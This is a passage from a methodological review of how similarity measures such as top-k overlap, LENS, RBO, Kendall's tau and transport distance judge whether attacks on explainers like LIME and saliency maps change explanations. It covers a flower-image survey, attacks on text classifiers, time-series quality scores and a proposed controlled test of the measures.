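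A difference between averages is also crude, because it depends on how a measure spreads its values between 0 and 1. A better test would be how often a randomly chosen attacked record has a lower similarity than a randomly chosen noisy one. A measure that can't distinguish the two would score 50% and a perfect one 100%, whatever its scale.

Even a perfect score would show only that the measure detects the attack used in the test. An attack designed to lower top-k overlap gives that measure an advantage over the others in the comparison.

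### The survey on flower images

Kamath and colleagues also ran a human study, in which participants saw a photograph of a flower with two saliency maps, one from the original image and one from an attacked or noisy version, without being told which was which. They reported that 70.4% of answers agreed with LENS precision and 29.6% with top-k overlap. This seems to be the only human test of measures for attacked maps among the studies discussed here, so it matters how they counted the answers.

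The question was whether both maps explained the image well. In the version below, map A is the original and map B is the altered one.

| Answer | Counted for |
|---|---|
| Both are similar and explain the image well | LENS |
| Both explain the image well but are dissimilar | LENS |
| Only A explains the image well, B is different | Top-k overlap |
| Only B explains the image well, A is different | LENS |
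| Neither explains the image well | Neither |

The way the answers were sorted favours LENS. Three of the four counted answers are treated as agreeing with LENS, so people who picked among those four at random would "agree with LENS" 75% of the time, which is more than the published 70.4%. People who gave two of those three answers were saying that the maps differ. For the pair with the 70.4% result, LENS precision was 0.93 and top-k overlap was 0.34, so someone who called those maps dissimilar was closer to top-k overlap but was counted as agreeing with LENS.

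Kamath and colleagues argue that a participant who accepts both maps, or prefers the attacked one, does not see the damage that a low overlap implies. This is a fair point about whether the attack made the map look worse, but both measures are meant to quantify how similar the two maps are. For one flower, more than half of the answers counted for LENS preferred the attacked map, and the wording of that option describes the other map as different.

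The appendix lists three results, of which the published one is the first:

| Change to the image | Counted for LENS | Top-k overlap | LENS precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k attack | 70.4% | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Top-k attack | 81.5% | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Random noise | 93.5% | 0.36 | 0.80 |

If people's answers followed LENS, the first pair should have had the most support, but it had the least. Kamath and colleagues do not give the number of participants. The percentages fit 19 of 27, 22 of 27 and 29 of 31 answers. If those were the real numbers, the first result would have a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 84%, and the differences between rows could easily be due to chance. The noise result is the most convincing, since 29 of 31 is well above the 75% expected from random answers. It suggests that people hardly object to maps altered by noise, even when top-k overlap is low.

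A better survey would ask people to rate how similar the maps are, then check which measure predicts their ratings. *Comparing Domain-Model Similarity Metrics Against Human Expert Ratings* (2026) did this for software models, with 39 comparisons. No metric came closest to the experts on all three kinds of model element. For relationships, the metric with scores closest to the experts' ratings, at an average distance of 0.13, gave no indication of which pairs were more alike. This can happen when a metric gives every pair a value near the experts' average, so a survey of saliency maps should report both how close each measure is to people's ratings and how well it reproduces their ranking of the pairs.

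### Text attacks under nine measures

In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) changed only the measure in their experiment. They attacked LIME, an explainer that removes random words from a text, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model whose weights become the word scores. Their classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model, which they ran on tweets and patients' descriptions of symptoms.

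The measured similarity between two explanations can depend heavily on the formula. In one example, a patient complains of heartburn and vomiting, and the attack replaces "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked". The similarity between the explanations before and after the attack is 0.90 by a Jaccard index weighted by LIME's scores, 0.75 by RBO with p = 0.5, 0.72 by the unweighted Jaccard index, 0.50 by Spearman's footrule and 0.10 by a measure reported as Kendall's tau.

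The attack succeeds when similarity falls to a chosen threshold, so 30% is a strict requirement and 60% a lenient one. For each measure and threshold they attacked 50 texts. The success rates on the symptom descriptions were:

| Measure | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spearman's footrule | 18% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| Jaccard index | 6% | 52% | 98% | 100% |
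| RBO, p = 0.5 | 6% | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 30% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 28% |
| Jaccard index, weighted by score | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% |

The results for the tweets were similar, with 95% to 100% for Kendall's tau and at most 5% for the weighted Jaccard index, so the same explainer can look extremely fragile or almost immune depending on the measure. Burger and colleagues conclude that Kendall's tau is useless here, that Jaccard and Spearman are too sensitive at the two lenient thresholds, and that RBO offers a good balance.

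The result for Kendall's tau does not apply to the coefficient defined earlier, because the formula that Burger and colleagues print counts the positions at which the two lists hold different words, instead of the pairs of words in reversed order. If the sixth word of a six-word list moves to the top, every position changes and their similarity is 0, but only 5 of the 15 pairs change order, so the usual tau is 0.33. LIME's random sampling can cause such moves even when the text stays the same, and Burger and colleagues attribute the near-perfect success rate to this instability. Their table does not include the obvious control, which is to run LIME twice on each unaltered text and count how often the second explanation passes the threshold.

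The thresholds do not mean the same thing for every measure either. For two lists of six words, a Jaccard index of 50% means that two words have been replaced. For RBO with p = 0.5, the success rates at 50% and 60% are identical, and this follows from the formula. Half of the total weight lies on first place. If the top word changes, RBO can be at most 0.5. If it stays, the overlap at depth d is at least 1/d, and RBO is at least

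0.5 × (1 + 0.5/2 + 0.25/3 + 0.125/4 + …) = 0.69

No pair of long lists can score between 0.5 and 0.69, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 does not change the results. At these thresholds, the result depends only on whether the top word changed.

It is also hard to tell from success rates alone whether a measure is too sensitive. Burger and colleagues regard rates near 100% as exaggerated and rates near 0% as a sign that the measure is too coarse. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many of these explanations became misleading. If nearly all of them did, the rates near 100% would be accurate.

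### How the measure steers the attack

In these experiments, the similarity measure guides the attack as well as scoring the result. The search ranks words by their effect on the prediction and tries several replacements for each. It keeps the replacement that lowers the similarity most, and stops once the similarity reaches the threshold. Each measure therefore produces its own set of attacked texts, so comparing success rates means comparing different attacks as well as different scores.

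A search guided by an overly sensitive measure stops too early. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, report that with the same kind of search and a 30% threshold, the smallest number of word replacements that sufficed for any symptom description was one under Kendall's tau and six under the Jaccard index. In the worked example with maps A, B and C, an attacker guided by top-2 overlap would stop at B, where the overlap is already 0, even though the peaks have moved by only one step.

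A coarse measure makes the attack keep searching until it has damaged the input. One attack at the 30% threshold changed "I have been having headaches" to "I have been assuming headaches" and made six other changes. If the new text means something else, the explanation ought to change. On a health record, a coarse measure could likewise lead the attack to change the readings so much that they describe a different patient.

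Some measures also give the search too little guidance. If no single replacement changes the score, the search has no basis for choosing among them, and a low success rate may only mean that the search got stuck. Burger and Walter tested this on about twenty texts per data set by replacing the step-by-step search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps several altered texts at once, combines them and retains the best. On the symptom descriptions, the success rate rose from 9% to 45% for RBO with p = 0.5 at the 30% threshold, and from 39% to 65% for RBO with p = 0.9 at 60%. It fell from 65% to 50% for the plain Jaccard index at 40%, so the genetic search did not do better under every measure.

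Part of LIME's apparent resistance under RBO was therefore a failure of the search. To compare measures fairly, an experimenter should collect attacked inputs from several searches and score the same collection with every measure. Burger and colleagues did something close to this when they rescored finished attacks with credit for synonyms. At the 60% threshold, the success rate on symptom descriptions fell from 100% to 0% under Spearman's footrule and stayed at 24% under RBO with p = 0.5. The attacks were the same before and after, so the whole difference came from the treatment of replaced words. However, each attack had targeted the unweighted measure, as in Burger's other test with synonyms.

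### Axioms for unequal lists

Measures can also be tested against requirements that any acceptable measure must meet, stated in advance. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) does this informally, rejecting cosine similarity for long explanations because random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular. This objection is weak because near-perpendicularity only means that unrelated signed maps score close to 0, as they do under correlation, and a known chance level is an advantage.

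Manna and Sett take the formal route. Their extension of Kendall's tau for unequal lists comes from Yoo and colleagues, who designed it to treat incomplete rankings neutrally. It rests on axioms that Moreno-Centeno and Escobedo set out in 2016 for distances between such rankings. Moreno-Centeno and Escobedo proved that exactly one distance satisfies their axioms, which removes the need to pick a parameter such as RBO's p. Manna and Sett convert the coefficient, τ̂, into a distance:

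d = 1 − (τ̂ + 1)/2

Identical orders have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.5 and opposite ones 1.

Axioms guarantee consistency, but they also have to suit the data. The distance belongs to a family that began with Kemeny and Snell, who required that relabelling the items in both rankings leave the distance unchanged. That rule is sensible for candidates in an election, but in a time series it means that three o'clock is no closer to four o'clock than to midnight, which is why rank correlation ignores the length of a shift. Axioms for saliency maps would have to make the distance depend on how far apart time steps are, while keeping the relabelling rule for attributes. If neutral treatment of missing items means leaving them out, two lists that share only two words, in the same order, would agree perfectly.

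The axioms also do not settle how to interpret the distance. Manna and Sett attack the prediction and want the explanation to change with it, so they treat a large distance as a good sign. On film reviews with two classes, LIME's average distance was 0.72 to 0.86, which corresponds to coefficients between −0.44 and −0.72, while the plain gradient's was only 0.04 to 0.20. The sign of the scores is one likely reason for this gap, though Manna and Sett do not discuss it. With two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so signed scores partly reverse their order when the class changes, even if the explainer still relies on the same words. Software often reports gradients as absolute values, which do not reverse. LIME's distances were smaller, at 0.54 to 0.72, on news articles with more than two classes, which fits this explanation. The distance may therefore mostly reflect a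 sign convention, even if it satisfies the axioms.

### Variation between records

Most experiments average their results over records, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls the most natural way to combine similarities. In *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) show that an average can hide large differences between individual time series. They replaced the 15% of each series that an explainer rated most important and recorded how far the model's score for its predicted class fell. For DeepSHAP, an explainer related to SHAP, the average fall was 0.66. Of the four series they display, two had a large fall and two had almost none. The points DeepSHAP rated important clustered in the short burst that determined the class in the first two series, but were scattered over the whole series in the other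 two, where it had apparently missed the evidence.

This experiment tests whether a map reflects the model and does not compare two maps, but the problem is the same for similarity after an attack. Wei and colleagues describe the spread of the results with two statistics. With m₂, m₃ and m₄ as the averages of the squared, cubed and fourth-power deviations from the mean,

skewness = m₃ / m₂^(3/2)

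excess kurtosis = m₄ / m₂² − 3

The researchers consider an explainer robust if skewness is strongly negative and kurtosis is high, which usually means that most records lie close together near the top and only a few lie far below. They computed both measures while replacing between 5% and 95% of the points, on one synthetic and 20 public data sets. The explainers with the best averages often, but not always, had the best spread too. On the synthetic data, two explainers came close to DeepSHAP on average but fell well behind it on spread.

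Kurtosis can be misleading by itself. Kernel SHAP had the worst averages but sometimes a high kurtosis, because it failed consistently, with results clustered tightly around zero.

A more serious problem for attacks is that the average, skewness and excess kurtosis can all look excellent even when some explanations are ruined. Suppose the similarity is 0.95 for 95 patients and 0.05 for the other five. The average is 0.91, the skewness is −4.1 and the excess kurtosis is 15, yet five patients have a ruined explanation, and an attacker may need only one. The fifth percentile, or the share of records whose similarity is too low for users to accept, would show this.

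### Agreement between quality scores on time series

Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, carried out 729 experiments on time series with nine explainers and six kinds of quality score. Four of the six scores compare saliency maps, each with a different formula:

| Quality | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity | Maps before and after randomising the network's weights | SSIM |
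| Sensitivity to class | Maps for the most and least likely class | Cosine similarity |
| Robustness | Maps before and after small random changes to the input | Size of the difference |
| Stability within a class | Maps of different series in the same class | Dynamic time warping |

The other two scores measure whether replacing important points affects the prediction (faithfulness) and whether the map highlights the labelled stretch of the series (localisation). The six scores were almost uncorrelated, and no explainer did well on all of them. Löffler and colleagues take this as evidence that each score captures a separate quality. That may be right, but a score that was pure noise would also be uncorrelated with the others. Ruling this out would require showing that each score gives similar results on new data or with a retrained network.

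The formulas may also explain some of the independence. Because the study never applied two measures to the same comparison, it can't separate differences between qualities from differences between measures. For instance, the robustness formula depends on the overall size of the scores, which cosine similarity ignores, and dynamic time warping allows for shifts in time that SSIM penalises.

Two versions of the faithfulness measure gave different results. One replaces the highest-scored points wherever they are, and the other replaces a connected stretch around the highest score. GradCAM, which takes its scores from a late layer of the network, did best on the first version and comparatively poorly on the second.

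Löffler and colleagues also scored random maps. In one test, these maps got a fairly high faithfulness score of 0.57, so the researchers concluded that their faithfulness scores are not entirely reliable. The random maps also got a high sanity score, which is unsurprising because two random maps are dissimilar whatever happens to the network.

### A controlled test for time series

None of these tests shows whether a measure responds correctly to a known change in a time-series saliency map. An experimenter could test this by editing such maps directly, without a model or an attack, so that any error would come from the measure.

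The example is an eight-hour record in which heart rate has a score of 6 at hour 2, potassium has a score of −3 at hour 4, and all other scores are zero. The table shows how four measures respond to seven edits. The windowed overlap matches scores that are in the same attribute, have the same sign, and are at most one hour apart. The transport distance converts absolute scores to shares and sums over both attributes.

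| Edit | Response wanted | Top-2 overlap | Windowed signed overlap | Cosine similarity | Transport distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores one hour later | Small change | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 hours |
| All scores three hours later | Larger change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 hours |
| Potassium changes from −3 to +3 | Clear change | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| All scores doubled | No change in pattern | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
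| Heart rate's 6 moves to potassium, same hour | Clear change | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Undefined |
| Heart rate falls to 3, potassium grows to −6 | Visible change | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 added to every empty cell | Almost no change | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.8 hours |

No measure gives the desired response in every row. The windowed overlap comes closest, partly because its window exactly fits the one-hour shift, but it does not detect the change in which attribute matters more.

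Real maps would be a harder test, with each edit applied at several strengths. A measure's response should grow steadily as a shift increases from one hour to two and then three, and the experimenter should compare that response with the similarity between maps of different patients. Reordering the columns in the same way in both maps should not change the score. Some of these checks take minutes and would catch mistakes in published descriptions. For example, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) adopts SIM, a measure from research on human gaze, and describes it as preserving spatial structure. But SIM adds up the smaller of the two normalised scores in each cell. This equals 1 minus half the sum of absolute differences between matching cells, so SIM, like that sum, ignores how far importance has moved.

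The test for changed signs can miss an important reversal. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* discards explainers whose scores differ in sign on more than 15% of features, then correlates the scores of the rest. In a table of 144 cells, reversing only the most important score changes 0.7% of the cells, so the explainer would pass.

Synthetic data would allow the same test on the whole system. If an experimenter plants a signal at hour 10 and then moves it to hour 12, an accurate map should also move by two hours. If the map does not, and the measure has already passed the simpler test, the fault lies with the model or the explainer.

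No formula can supply the column of wanted responses. Whether an hour's shift is small depends on the patient and the decision, and an engineer watching a turbine may care about seconds. None of these studies had clinicians or engineers judge pairs of time-series maps from before and after an attack. Such a study would need pairs that cover every kind of edit, including unchanged maps, and some pairs should appear twice to show how consistent each person is. Several experts should rate each pair, because a measure can't be expected to match experts more closely than they match one another.
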